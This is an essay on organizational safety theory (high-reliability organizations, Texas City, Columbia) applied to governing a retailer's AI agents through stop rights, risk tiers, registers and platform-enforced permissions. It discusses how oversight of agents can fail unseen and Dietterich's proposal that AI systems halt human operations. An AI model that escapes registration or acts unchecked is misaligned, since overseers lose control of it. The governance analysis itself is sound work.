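The principle of deference to expertise does not specify where the expert works, though it is often cited in support of frontline authority. On a flight deck, the expert is often the sailor nearest the danger. Relevant knowledge about an AI agent is more scattered. If the clothing agent's messages strike customers as rude, the clothing team probably knows most about the problem. If all five agents begin to misread dates after the vendor updates its model, the team may see only the complaints about its own agent,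 while the oversight office can see the pattern and the vendor's engineers can find the cause. Under the principle, the team would handle the first problem, and the office or the vendor would handle the second. The principle therefore counts against any fixed assignment of decisions, whether centralized or federated.

### The engineers' critique

Dulac and colleagues thought Perrow was too pessimistic, but they also thought the Berkeley group was too optimistic. They objected to Roberts's proposed definition, which counts an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. It is hard to think of an organization that would not qualify, they argued, because a hazardous plant could in principle fail every second. They preferred to measure the accident rate for a given activity during a given period, and said, without giving figures,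 that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

Their main objection was that the organizations studied were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers deliberately keep aircraft far apart. A carrier in peacetime can delay flights, send aircraft elsewhere or wait for better weather. La Porte and Consolini had themselves written that these organizations had nearly full technical knowledge of what they did. If so, the organizations' good records fit Perrow's theory, which predicts few accidents of the kind he described in such systems. Dulac and colleagues contrast these organizations with the space shuttle, which had a little over 4,000 components in its most critical category and at any time flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems with them.

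High-reliability organizations also differ from most others in their goals. Safety is the main purpose of air traffic control, and a carrier crew on a peacetime exercise loses little by canceling a flight. Most organizations have other main goals, which can compete with safety. Before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the space station, whatever its managers had told them about safety. Commercial pressure can also compete with safety, as it did at BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion.

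Dulac and colleagues add that goals on carriers change in wartime, and cite the grounding of the Enterprise as a sign of how combat affects performance. The example does not fit, because Rochlin and colleagues report that the ship ran onto a rock off San Diego, and they tentatively link the grounding to a difficult exercise that combined two usually separate ones. The case may strengthen the objection, since a crowded peacetime schedule seems to have been enough to cause trouble on one of the ships Rochlin's group studied.

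Junior sailors had the well-known right to stop flight operations, but they could decide only in that direction. Leveson and colleagues explain that aborting a landing moves the aircraft to a safe state, usually in empty airspace, so the sailor does not need to know what the rest of the system is doing. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly toward an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and such near misses have occurred. Leveson and colleagues would still let the pilot abort, but they want the airport to make that decision safe by changing its runways or procedures, which individual pilots cannot do.

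Dulac and colleagues draw their warning about uncoordinated local decisions from an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher. In March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design and operation, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how those decisions would combine. Each decision could seem reasonable to the person who made it.

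Zeebrugge is good evidence against letting each unit set its own rules without regard to the others, but weaker evidence against giving frontline workers the authority to stop work. Designers and planners made several of these decisions long before the voyage, and the accident does not show that a crew member with the right to halt the departure would have made matters worse. A sailor who had that right and knew that the doors were open might have saved the ship. Even Dulac and colleagues consider a frontline right to halt necessary when there is no time to ask.

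### What the high-reliability researchers reply

The Berkeley researchers had anticipated some of this. Rochlin and colleagues noted in 1987 that air traffic controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of what is possible, for example by keeping aircraft five miles apart. They regarded carriers as the harder case because crews worked much closer to those limits. They also answered the charge that carriers were stable by pointing out that, although the technology changed slowly, the people changed constantly and the organization had to rebuild its skills about every 18 months.

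La Porte gave a broader reply in 1994, after Sagan had presented the two theories as rivals. According to Bourrier, La Porte saw the research as a follow-up to Perrow's work, not a competing theory. This answers much of the critique, because if the aim was to describe how careful organizations avoid accidents, then keeping plenty of slack is one of the findings. But studies of systems with slack cannot show that Perrow was wrong about systems without it.

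Rochlin later regretted the name "high-reliability organization" because it suggested that the group had measured the organizations against an absolute standard. He preferred "reliability-seeking." Roberts acknowledges that the group studied parts of larger organizations, and that most research in the field still begins by picking organizations that seem reliable. Without comparable organizations that had accidents, researchers can't tell which practices improve reliability. Roberts tells an apocryphal story about an army gun crew in which one man always stood aside with an outstretched arm and a clenched fist. A veteran finally explained that the man was standing as if to hold the crew's horses, which the army no longer used. A researcher who studied only that crew might have mistaken the gesture for a useful practice.

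*High reliability organizations* (2019) observes that researchers could assess organizations on the five principles before a serious failure occurs. Following both high and low scorers for several years would then give a much fairer test than another study of a successful organization.

The two sides are closer in practice than their theories suggest. Dulac and colleagues accept that carriers have a very strong safety culture and that other organizations should copy many aspects of it. The Berkeley researchers never said that every company could do so. Bourrier points out that the term "high-reliability organization" originally meant one that society did not permit to fail, a condition few companies meet, and that the Berkeley group did not intend to make recommendations. The label still became a mark of excellence, and hospitals adopted it enthusiastically, though Bourrier doubts that the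 health system is or ever will be a high-reliability organization.

### Dietterich's proposal for AI

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied these ideas to AI before companies had today's kind of agents. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he argued that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organization. The uses he had in mind were self-driving cars, surgical robots, policing and weapons. His list of principles uses the original name for the fifth, "under-specification of structures," and includes the rule that any person can raise an alarm and halt operations.

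Dietterich wanted designers to build the principles into the technology. An AI system should check its own behavior for anomalies, draw on several different models in case one contains a critical error, and keep track of its own and its operators' expertise so that it can send each problem to the right person. Organizations should also not use AI where they cannot themselves achieve high reliability. In 15 deployments of face recognition, the South Wales police found 234 people with outstanding warrants and received 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were false. Dietterich thought a police force might manage this by having people check every alarm. But the same tool would be unacceptable in a body camera, because an officer facing someone believed to be armed could not check the alarm.

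The boldest proposal was that AI systems should also monitor the people, with the authority to halt operations if they detected overconfidence, complacency or inattention in the team. This is less alarming because halting is often the safer choice, but the problem of the busy airport also applies here. The system would also have to judge the team's state of mind correctly, and an organization would soon remove its authority if it wrongly stopped work every week.

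Practice since then has been more modest. Tencent's CodeBuddy pauses for approval only at points that people chose in advance. IMDA suggests collecting figures on reviewers, which might reveal some of the inattention that worried Dietterich, but people still decide what to do with them. Even the simplest of the carrier practices is easy to overlook. PwC's allocation of duties, for example, names nobody with the authority to stop its agents.

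### When the findings would apply to agents

The carrier studies do not establish that frontline units should oversee AI agents in general. Together with the critique, they suggest fairly specific conditions under which an organization could safely give a frontline unit authority over an agent, above all the authority to stop it:

1. Stopping leaves things in a safe state. A halted marketing agent merely sends no messages. If the retailer's grocery agent also sends warnings about contaminated food, halting it reduces one danger and increases another. The retailer would have to move the warnings to a separate system first.
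2. Someone can see the trouble in time. A sailor can see an obstruction on the deck. An agent's errors may be buried in thousands of log entries, so the team needs alerts or samples that it can read at a human pace.
3. The staff know what normal operation looks like. The carrier's listeners caught errors because they knew the routine. A team cannot do this if the vendor keeps changing the model without telling it.
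4. A mistaken halt does the employee no harm. This includes indirect harm. If the clothing team loses its bonus when sales fall, a promise not to discipline anyone for stopping the agent is not worth much.
5. The people checking can fail independently. Two reviewers who read the same summary, written by the same model, are closer to one reviewer than to two.
6. The center has done its work beforehand. It has taught the common premises and limited the links between units, so that a local decision stays local or at least fits with the others.

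The third condition may become harder to meet as agents improve. In a draft paper, *The case for experiential knowledge*, Rochlin (1989) reported that operators in the organizations the group studied feared the effects of more advanced equipment. They expected it to take away their spare capacity and the small errors that taught them to avoid large ones. Errors might become rarer but more serious, and the operators would have too little experience to act when the automatic system failed. Similarly, if an agent takes over a marketing team's messages to customers, the team's newer members may, after two years, never have handled a difficult complaint themselves. The team could keep some of its skill by continuing to write some of the messages itself, but the agent would then save less labor.

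These conditions support giving different rights to different people even within one team. Any member of the clothing team could safely have the right to stop the clothing agent's promotional messages, as long as the company protects them from the consequences. The carrier studies do not support letting the lowest-ranked person present raise the agent's discount limit, because raising it does not move the agent toward a safe state, it can affect the other four lines, and the person who wants it raised usually has a sales target.

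The retailer can learn from its mistakes more safely than a carrier can. According to criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993 and Roberts repeats, a high-reliability organization is reluctant to learn by ordinary trial and error because it might not survive the first error. The retailer can survive a bad discount, so it can try a new agent on 100 customers, let the team make mistakes with it, and find out whether they notice them.

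## The case for a central, independent safety function

The carrier studies support letting junior employees stop dangerous work, but not letting managers accept a larger risk to meet a target, for example by postponing a repair or making an exception to a rule. Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who found normal accident theory too narrow, argues that companies should not leave such decisions to their business units. He says safety specialists should take part in them and report through their own chain of command to the chief executive. He based this argument mainly on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

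### The explosion at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a processing unit overfilled a tall distillation column. At 1:04 p.m., the liquid was 158 feet high, according to the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated. The control system displayed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened and sent liquid to a drum that vented into the open air. The drum also overflowed, and a cloud of flammable vapor formed and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. Webb (2009), an engineer at another chemical company, writes in *Prescription*, a reply to Hopkins, that all of the dead had been in wooden trailers near the unit.

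The danger was known. Between 1994 and 2004 the unit's drum was involved in eight serious incidents, two fires and six releases that left vapor at ground level. The Chemical Safety Board's report also quotes a "key risk" for 2005: "Texas City kills someone." Hopkins argues that such news did not reach leaders with both the power and the inclination to act on it.

BP ran its sites as freestanding businesses. At Texas City, the engineer Sean Brady writes, one site leader was responsible for profits, safety and the environment. The refinery had a manager for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. This manager knew the subject well and had co-written an article about an earlier incident at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. But the manager reported to a health and safety manager whose bonus scheme measured only personal safety, meaning injuries such as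 falls and cuts. The process safety manager had no reporting line to the site leader or to the vice president for health and safety at head office. Head office wrote safety standards but left each site to make sure it met them.

BP centralized its financial targets but left the prevention of explosions to individual sites. Maintenance spending at Texas City had already fallen by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. After the two companies merged, head office still challenged every refinery to cut its budget by another 25 percent. Hopkins suggests looking at what a company centralizes to find out what matters to it. McDonald's, for example, centralizes quality control because it wants customers to have the same experience everywhere.

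### What the Baker panel found

BP set up and paid for an outside review of its five US refineries at the Chemical Safety Board's urging. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, concluded that BP had given its refinery managers wide discretion without making clear what it expected of them on process safety, who was responsible for it, or who would be held accountable for failures.

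The panel thought BP's system of delegation logical in theory, and identified four ways in which it failed in practice:

1. Responsibilities were unclear. At times nobody was clearly responsible for work such as analyzing the risks of a change to the plant.
2. Each manager monitored the one below, with few independent checks. One bad working relationship could therefore cut the chain between a refinery and the board of directors.
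3. Plant managers had detailed financial targets but none for process safety. Through 2005 the only safety indicators in their business plans were counts of injuries.
4. BP rarely held anyone accountable for process safety. After the explosion it dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors, while the plant manager went on paid leave.

BP also combined the refineries' figures, so formal reports to the head of refining and marketing didn't show how any one refinery was doing. Seven functions and posts at head office were involved in process safety, but the Baker panel called them "weak process safety voices." Three executives who also had to meet budgets and production schedules made many of the most important decisions about the refineries. The panel wanted a high-ranking process safety leader to take part in those decisions.

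The same report contains evidence that the structure was not the only cause. BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State operated under the same rules as the others and had a very strong safety culture. In the panel's survey, 95 percent of its employees in relevant jobs agreed that the refinery encouraged people to raise process safety concerns, compared with 72 percent at Texas City and 67 percent at Toledo. Cherry Point was smaller than some of the others and had a stable workforce, and 60 volunteers from all ranks spent a day each month on its safety committee.

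BP's head office had sent the refineries so many programs that managers complained of "initiative overload." One program was a standard for safe driving, which many refinery workers thought had little to do with their work. BP's central staff were therefore busy as well as weak, and more instructions from them would not have helped much. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that the panel was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion. The panel's conclusion about delegation describes how BP managed five refineries and does not show how far delegation caused this accident.

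### Specialists inside the unit who answer to someone outside it

In an interview with Kerin in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an article marking the anniversary of a British chemical plant disaster, Hopkins says a company should gather its engineers or process risk specialists into a separate function, under a chief engineer or chief risk officer who answers directly to the chief executive. The specialists would work inside the business units, but senior specialists would judge their performance instead of the unit's manager. The specialists would receive no bonus for production, profit or cutting costs.

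Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, distinguish between solid and dotted lines on an organization chart. A solid line connects an employee to the boss who sets goals and gives rewards. Its influence goes beyond pay, because people also want their boss's approval. A dotted line connects an employee to someone who only receives information or gives advice. If a site's safety manager has a solid line to the site's boss and a dotted line to head office, head office hears about a decision only when the site chooses to consult it. Hopkins would swap the lines. The safety manager would still serve the site every day, but the site's boss could no longer settle a disagreement alone.

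In a companion paper, Monteiro and colleagues (2020) describe this as a balance between functional centralization and physical decentralization. Specialists who work on site know the plant, and their separate chain of command gives their objections some weight. Hopkins derives the design from the high-reliability principle of deference to expertise. A company can hardly defer to engineers if a manager who knows less can overrule them before anyone senior hears their case. The principle supports a central function here because the relevant expert is an engineer and the frontline manager has a production target.

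The design does not fully solve Perrow's dilemma, because an objection raised through a separate reporting line takes time. Monteiro and colleagues limit their argument to managerial decisions that involve planning and investment, which can wait a few days. Their argument does not rule out letting an operator shut down a unit immediately.

BP adopted a version of the remedy only after its second disaster, the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Its new safety function placed specialists in the operating units with "defined intervention rights." Hopkins told Kerin that the change led to a significant improvement in process safety, but gave no figures. The oil spill, one of the worst in history, had also given BP many other reasons to become more careful.

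### Three decisions at one oil company

In 2016 and 2017, Monteiro and colleagues observed meetings, interviewed staff and read documents in the exploration and production business of an unnamed oil and gas company. The company had tried to centralize safety, but its site safety managers still reported mainly to the site's boss and only secondarily to head office. In a similar reorganization of human resources, the company made head office the main reporting line and the site's boss the secondary one.

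In the first case, two production facilities had similar safety systems, each with one more pump than it needed, and each lost its spare to repairs. One facility treated this as a change in risk, analyzed it and paid for an expensive temporary backup. The other filled in its forms, decided that nothing had changed and ran for almost two months without a spare. Head office's specialists took no part in that decision. A government regulator inspected both facilities and shut the second one down.

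In the second case, two operators suffered severe injuries. The company's engineers had revised a standard to require crews on any oil well to separate the gas from the fluid and burn it off. One regional unit did not have enough burning equipment under its contract. After a simple hazard review, its own staff approved an exception without consulting the engineers who wrote the standard. The exception let gas escape into the air while someone checked the surroundings with portable detectors. The unit approved three similar exceptions in two months. On the day of the accident, nobody did the checks, and the gas caught fire two hours after work began.

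In the third case, which ended better, two senior managers asked a head office specialist to look for bad practices in maintenance work. The specialist found that site workers were removing and replacing bolts on pressurized pipes, following a company procedure that left out important requirements of the published engineering standard. The managers suspended the practice immediately, although this disrupted expensive maintenance schedules. Monteiro and colleagues conclude from this case that good leaders are not enough, because the sites' own safety staff had never questioned the procedure.

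The second case fits Hopkins's hypothesis best. The people who wanted the exception also approved it, and the people who understood the danger had no say. The other two are more ambiguous. The facility that paid for a backup pump belonged to the same decentralized company as the one that did not. The faulty bolting procedure came from a department that served all the sites, so the sites went wrong by following central guidance. Head office's process safety group also had only one technical expert, with what the study calls an impossible workload, so a direct reporting line to that expert would not have helped much.

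The study's design limits what it can establish. The researchers looked for examples of the effects of decentralization in one company, chosen because it was highly decentralized, and one of them had proposed the hypothesis. The cases show how decentralization can lead to a bad decision, but a centralized company might have made three equally bad decisions for other reasons.

### What gives a specialist influence

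Balu (2018) examined Hopkins's claim from the specialists' side in *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, a study of 30 professionals in nine Australian resource companies. Structure mattered to their influence, but so did the support of leaders, the company's management systems and the specialist's own credibility. A solid reporting line to head office would thus be one source of influence among several.

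Balu measured how much influence the professionals thought they had and did not compare accident rates. Specialists may feel influential in a company that is about to have a disaster, or feel ignored in one that quietly takes their advice. The findings still help explain why the bolting case ended well, since the specialist had no formal power over the sites but had two senior managers who wanted to hear bad news. A company that relies on such managers loses this protection when they move on. BP's refineries had a high turnover of plant managers, and the Baker panel thought this had hurt safety leadership.

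### NASA after Columbia

A formal structure can also weaken over time, as it did at NASA. The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem," but the board found that this was not true in practice and that safety staff had kept silent when they should have spoken up.

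The board traced the problem back four decades. In the early 1960s, the human space flight program funded NASA's reliability office, which had disappeared by 1963. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programs they oversaw. In 1986, investigators of the Challenger accident called for an independent office with direct authority. NASA created a headquarters office without that authority, and safety work elsewhere still depended on other programs and centers for money. Government auditors objected to this arrangement in 1990, but NASA had not changed it by Columbia's final flight.

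The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost (Troxell, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis*). According to the text of the recommendation on Spaceflight Now, only the authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

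The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought a reliable organization had to be able to work in both centralized and decentralized ways, and it praised NASA's ability to solve unforeseen problems during missions. The engineers who studied the foam strike had the right expertise but little direct connection to the managers running the mission. An independent authority would have given them someone else to go to.

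NASA appointed an admiral, Walter Cantrell, as its first technical authority in August 2004. A few months later it gave its chief engineer a role in approving launches that Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) describes as independent in both management and funding. In a report carried by SpaceRef, the outside group that checked NASA's progress concluded that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. Seven members of the group were less satisfied, and warned in their own observations that judging the recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, *Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*).

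After the first shuttle flight following the accident, NASA moved technical authority from the separate organization into its existing engineering departments. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later system in which the agency's head delegates authority to the chiefs of engineering, safety and health, who delegate it to people at the space centers. Programs do not pay for these people. According to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), a management council reviewed the arrangement and kept both the structure and the independent funding. NASA had failed to provide such funding after Apollo and Challenger. The result resembles Hopkins's design, in which specialists work near the operations they oversee and get their authority from the top of the organization.

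It is hard to tell whether the reform made flights safer. The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011 and lost no more crews. But it had lost two crews in its first 113 missions, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing another 22 safely without any reform.

### Bad rules from a distance

Webb objects that central rules can make people less attentive, and tests Hopkins's argument on the Texas City trailers. In September 2004 a manager wanted to place a trailer for contractors less than 150 feet from the unit that later exploded. A young engineer led the required safety review and took it seriously, but nobody from the unit attended. The team discussed the danger of forklift trucks, because a company bulletin had described a death at another site, but it did not consider an explosion. A form required a further analysis for any trailer within 350 feet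 of a processing unit. The engineer mistook another checklist for that analysis, so nobody carried it out. In Webb's view, the team was trying to complete the procedure instead of managing the risk.

Better compliance would not have saved everyone. Eleven of the 22 people in the trailer died, and Webb estimates that five or six would probably have died even at 350 feet. The missing analysis would have predicted no deaths. It would have used a method from Amoco's head office, which assumed that trailers tend to roll in an explosion and so protect the people inside, but Texas City tied its trailers down because of hurricanes. A summer student had pointed this out in 1995, but apparently nobody acted on it.

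This is a serious objection to governing sites by rules from a distance. It is a weaker objection to Hopkins's remedy, because a specialist at the refinery could have seen that the trailers were tied down and told the people who wrote the method. The separate chain of command would then have been a channel for local knowledge as well as a source of authority. But Webb also suspects that the refinery's process safety manager had misunderstood the procedure, and if so, even a specialist there might have missed the error.

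Specialists based in a unit can also lose touch with its work if they spend their days preparing reports for head office. Or they may grow too close to the unit. Monteiro and colleagues stress how much people want their boss's approval, and people presumably also want the approval of colleagues they see every day. A company could rotate its specialists to prevent this, but each new arrival would need time to learn how the site works.

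### What disasters leave out

Most of the evidence for Hopkins's hypothesis comes from organizations that had already had a disaster. Monteiro and colleagues add the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The plant's owner had kept severe accidents off its central list of risks because the plant was supposed to deal with them. But investigators rarely write long reports on companies that haven't had a disaster. Suppose that 80 of 100 oil companies are decentralized and that 5 percent of each kind have a disaster. Four of the five disasters will occur in decentralized companies, even though decentralization made no difference. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to compare accident rates in centralized and decentralized companies with similar hazards.

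Monteiro and colleagues concede that decentralized companies may operate safely, but they argue that when many units each weigh safety against production, one of them is more likely to make a careless decision eventually. This is plausible, and the exceptions that led to the gas fire illustrate it well. However, central control carries a similar risk with wider effects, because a careless rule from head office, such as Amoco's assumption about trailers, can endanger every site that follows it rather than just one.

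### A specialist in the electronics team

The case for Hopkins's design is therefore strongest for exceptions to safety rules. Suppose the retailer's electronics team wants to drop the two-hour delay on its agent's messages for a holiday sale. If the team's own analyst objects, the head of electronics can overrule the analyst, and the oversight office may never hear about it. Under Hopkins's design, the office would employ a specialist who sits with the electronics team, reads its agent's messages every day and earns no bonus from the team's sales. The specialist could refuse the exception, and the head of electronics would have to appeal to the office or the chief executive. Anyone on the team could still stop the agent.

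The arrangement would be federated if the specialist enforced only the minimum rules, and centralized if the team also needed the specialist's consent for most other decisions. The retailer would also need a single place to send requests for exceptions. Staff at the oil company sometimes took a question to a second group of head office experts when they disliked the first group's answer.

Five full-time specialists would be expensive for a business whose agents mostly send discounts. The retailer could start by assigning one specialist to groceries, where an agent also sends warnings about contaminated food, and have another cover the other four lines. The second specialist would need enough time to read the messages, or they would be as overworked as the oil company's single expert. Companies that build AI face a similar choice about where their own safety staff should report, but the risks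 are much larger.

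## The federated compromise in companies and public bodies

Few organizations will pay for a specialist in every unit that runs an agent. Guidance published in 2026 mostly recommends a cheaper, federated arrangement. A central function writes minimum rules, keeps a register of all agents and runs a shared platform that gives each agent an identity and enforces its permissions. The organization sorts agents into risk tiers and lets frontline units approve their own agents below a certain tier. Consultancies and software vendors wrote most of this guidance, and they sell the advice and platforms it recommends. Governments have less to gain from recommending this arrangement, but their guidance is less specific.

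### Official guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's IMDA wrote its framework for agents and issued the current version, 1.5, in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA wants a central system to issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, so that the organization can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. Each identity should be traceable to a person, a department or a supervising agent. IMDA leaves open who should handle most other duties. In its illustration, which has no central AI office, leaders decide which uses to permit, cybersecurity teams set baseline safeguards, and product teams build, test and monitor the agents.

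IMDA also prefers limits built into software over instructions in a prompt. An agent told not to open the payroll database may misread the instruction or lose track of it, but a database that rejects the agent's identity keeps it out regardless of how the prompt is worded.

One of IMDA's examples is the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees and sorts agents into five levels by how much they can do and how closely people supervise them. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it will not allow the highest levels of autonomy until that software is in place. IMDA describes MSD's procedure but not its results, so the example does not show whether tiers prevent harm.

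US federal rules cover AI in general. Under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued on April 3, 2025, agencies had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. According to Mondaq, major agencies also had 90 days to convene an AI governance board, and national security systems are exempt. OODA Loop reports that agencies must publish their uses of AI every year and apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, independent review and human oversight. "High-impact" is the only threshold, and agencies have more freedom with AI below it. The policy wiki PolicyRisk still listed the memorandum as in force in May 2026.

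The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates." They are supposed to both spread lower-risk AI through their agencies and mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI. An officer whose superiors want faster adoption has a reason to classify fewer uses as high-impact. Hopkins wanted separate reporting lines to prevent this kind of conflict.

### One agent, from request to wider permissions

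The fullest description of the federated model is AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units*. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business and sells platforms for running agents. In its model, a central council sets the minimum rules, keeps the register and holds a kill switch for events that threaten the whole company. Each business unit names a governance lead, who sits on the council and is responsible for the unit's compliance. The units build and run the agents. The agents fall into four tiers, which the table's last column applies to the retailer.

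| Tier | Agents in it | Who approves | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety-critical or customer-facing | The central function | An agent that sends offers to customers |
| 2 | Working across units or with shared data | The central function, after reviewing access to data | An agent that compares sales in all five lines |
| 3 | Internal to one unit | The unit, within central rules | An agent that drafts offers for an employee to send |
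| 4 | Personal productivity, with no power to change shared systems | Nobody; the platform registers it automatically | An assistant that summarizes an employee's documents |

Suppose the toys team has not yet launched its agent. It starts with a modest version that reads the toys line's purchase records and drafts offers, which an employee checks and sends. An analyst searches the register, finds that the clothing team has a similar agent, and copies its template. The analyst then records the new agent's owner, purpose, data and tools. The platform creates an identity that can read only toy purchases, connects the agent to the company's logs and adds it to the register. This version belongs in tier 3, so the head of toy marketing can approve it the same day.

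Two months later, the toys team wants the agent to send the offers itself. This requires only one more tool, but adding it moves the agent to tier 1 because the agent's mistakes would now reach customers. The oversight office tests the agent on a small group of customers and checks that the platform applies the two-hour delay and the daily limit on offers before granting the tool. The team still chooses the toys and the wording.

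The team later notices that people who buy baby food often buy toddler toys a year afterward, so it asks for access to grocery purchases. The agent is already in the top tier, but access to another line's data requires a new review. After consulting the grocery team, the office lets the agent see only whether a customer has bought baby food in the past year. If the analyst had skipped the request and told the agent to look in the grocery records, the platform would have blocked it, because the agent's identity did not include access to them.

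The team asked for all of these changes, but the vendor could also change the agent's behavior by updating its model. IMDA therefore advises organizations to define in advance which changes trigger a new review. AWS would also consider autonomy when assigning tiers, since a highly autonomous agent inside one unit may need closer oversight than a limited agent that works across units.

All five of the retailer's agents write to customers, so under AWS's criteria they all need central approval, and the teams can approve little more than drafts on their own. The retailer could give the teams more discretion by moving the threshold, for example by letting a team approve any agent that offers less than $1,000 in discounts a day.

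### Queues and unapproved agents

Advocates of federation argue mainly that central review causes harmful delays. Suppose the retailer's staff request 12 new agents a week and the oversight office can review 10. After 26 weeks, 52 requests are waiting, and a new one takes more than five weeks to reach the front. If the teams approve the harmless two-thirds themselves, the office receives four requests a week and can spend two and a half times as long on each, which can improve its review of dangerous agents.

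Teams that have to wait may also build agents without permission. AWS says the central team should mainly aim to make the approved route faster than the workaround. The consultancy BCG recommends "golden paths," templates that already connect a new agent to the identity system, the register and the monitoring tools, and says they cut weeks of preparation to a day. In *Federated AI Architectures*, Verbraeken and Robin of Deloitte propose leaving a low-risk agent on its unit's own software platform if it uses only that platform's data. They would put high-risk agents and those that span several systems on a central platform, where risk, legal and IT staff can monitor them.

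The arithmetic of the queue is sound, but AWS gives no figures for its claim that slow approval leads to unapproved agents. Employees may also build agents without knowing that they need approval. For *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report*, the software vendor Zapier surveyed 200 technical leaders and practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 93 percent said governance constraints at least occasionally kept AI projects from reaching production. This does not show that the reviews were too slow or too strict, because reviews are meant to stop some projects.

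### Rules that nobody can check

Nick Koleits, a consultant at the Australian firm Mantel, agrees that central teams become bottlenecks and rarely know the business processes that agents carry out. But in Public Spectrum's *Your operating model is producing a false sense of AI governance*, Koleits raises the main objection to the federated model. If the center cannot see which agents exist, what they decide and whether anyone checks their work, the model "behaves like an ungoverned decentralised one in practice." Koleits considers this worse than open decentralization because executives believe they have the agents under control.

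In Koleits's hypothetical example, a policy manager in a government department uses an AI coding assistant to build a workflow that screens grant applications. After it runs for six months without review, the department learns from a budget shortfall that a missing condition has led the agent to approve ineligible applicants. The multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied had a similar weakness, because it had a charter but could not yet check whether it was being followed.

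BCG describes an unnamed biopharmaceutical company with hundreds of agents, where each software platform had its own governance. The company duplicated work, applied inconsistent standards and could not see what its agents cost. BCG calls this arrangement federated governance and recommends centralized governance instead, but it would still let teams choose the technology they build on, under common rules enforced by software. That is federated oversight as defined here, so BCG and AWS disagree less than their terms suggest. The example is also evidence more of waste than of danger, because BCG reports no harm from the agents.

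Both firms want the platform to do much of the enforcing. Under BCG's design, the platform blocks unregistered agents from using company systems, whether or not their builders knew the rules. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) likewise proposes that one shared policy component check the actions of all agents, so that developers do not have to write separate approval and data-protection rules into each. This design lacks evidence from use, and it risks common-cause failure, because one mistake in the shared policy could loosen the limits on every agent at once.

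A shared platform also can't monitor everything. Verbraeken and Robin say it is usually unrealistic to send every request through one gateway when some agents run inside products such as SAP's business software. They would collect records of those agents' activity, so the center could watch the agents but not necessarily block them. MSD is stricter and confines agents that come with a vendor's product to that product's ecosystem by default. This prevents some useful connections but limits the damage that MSD might fail to notice.

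AWS regards central control as a temporary stage for most companies, although it accepts that heavily regulated ones may keep it permanently. It suggests that signs a unit is ready for more independence include two quarters without a critical incident and registration of more than 90 percent of its agents. Neither sign is convincing without good visibility, because incidents may have gone unnoticed and a company can't calculate the share of agents registered without some way of counting the unregistered ones.

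### How common each arrangement is

Nobody seems to have measured conclusively how many organizations use each arrangement. Verdantix's judgment that federation is most common rests on conversations. Heidrick & Struggles' *2025 Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Analytics Officers Artificial Intelligence Report*, from an executive search firm, reports that most organizations have centralized or hybrid structures in which a central body sets the limits, and that US companies tend toward the hybrid. This "hybrid" category may well include what Verdantix calls federated, so the two could be describing the same companies.

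Several surveys instead cover controls. *The State of AI Development in 2026* (Alexander, 2026) presents a survey by the software vendor OutSystems, and Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl* gives that survey's sample and dates. The consultancy McKinsey published its results in *State of AI trust in 2026*, and *Context Engineering* (2026) reports figures from Deloitte.

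| Sponsor | Sample | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutSystems | 1,879 IT leaders worldwide | December 2025 to January 2026 | 12 percent use a central platform to control the spread of AI; 41 percent rely mainly on project-level or ad hoc rules |
| McKinsey | About 500 organizations | December 2025 to January 2026 | About 30 percent reach level three of four in governing agents |
| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries | Published in 2026 | 21 percent have a mature model for governing agents |

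These figures suggest that many companies lack the means of enforcement that a federated arrangement needs, though all three sponsors sell products or services to companies that feel unprepared. The figures do not show who holds the decision rights, since a company may use a central platform to enforce rules that its units wrote, or have a central office approve every agent by email.

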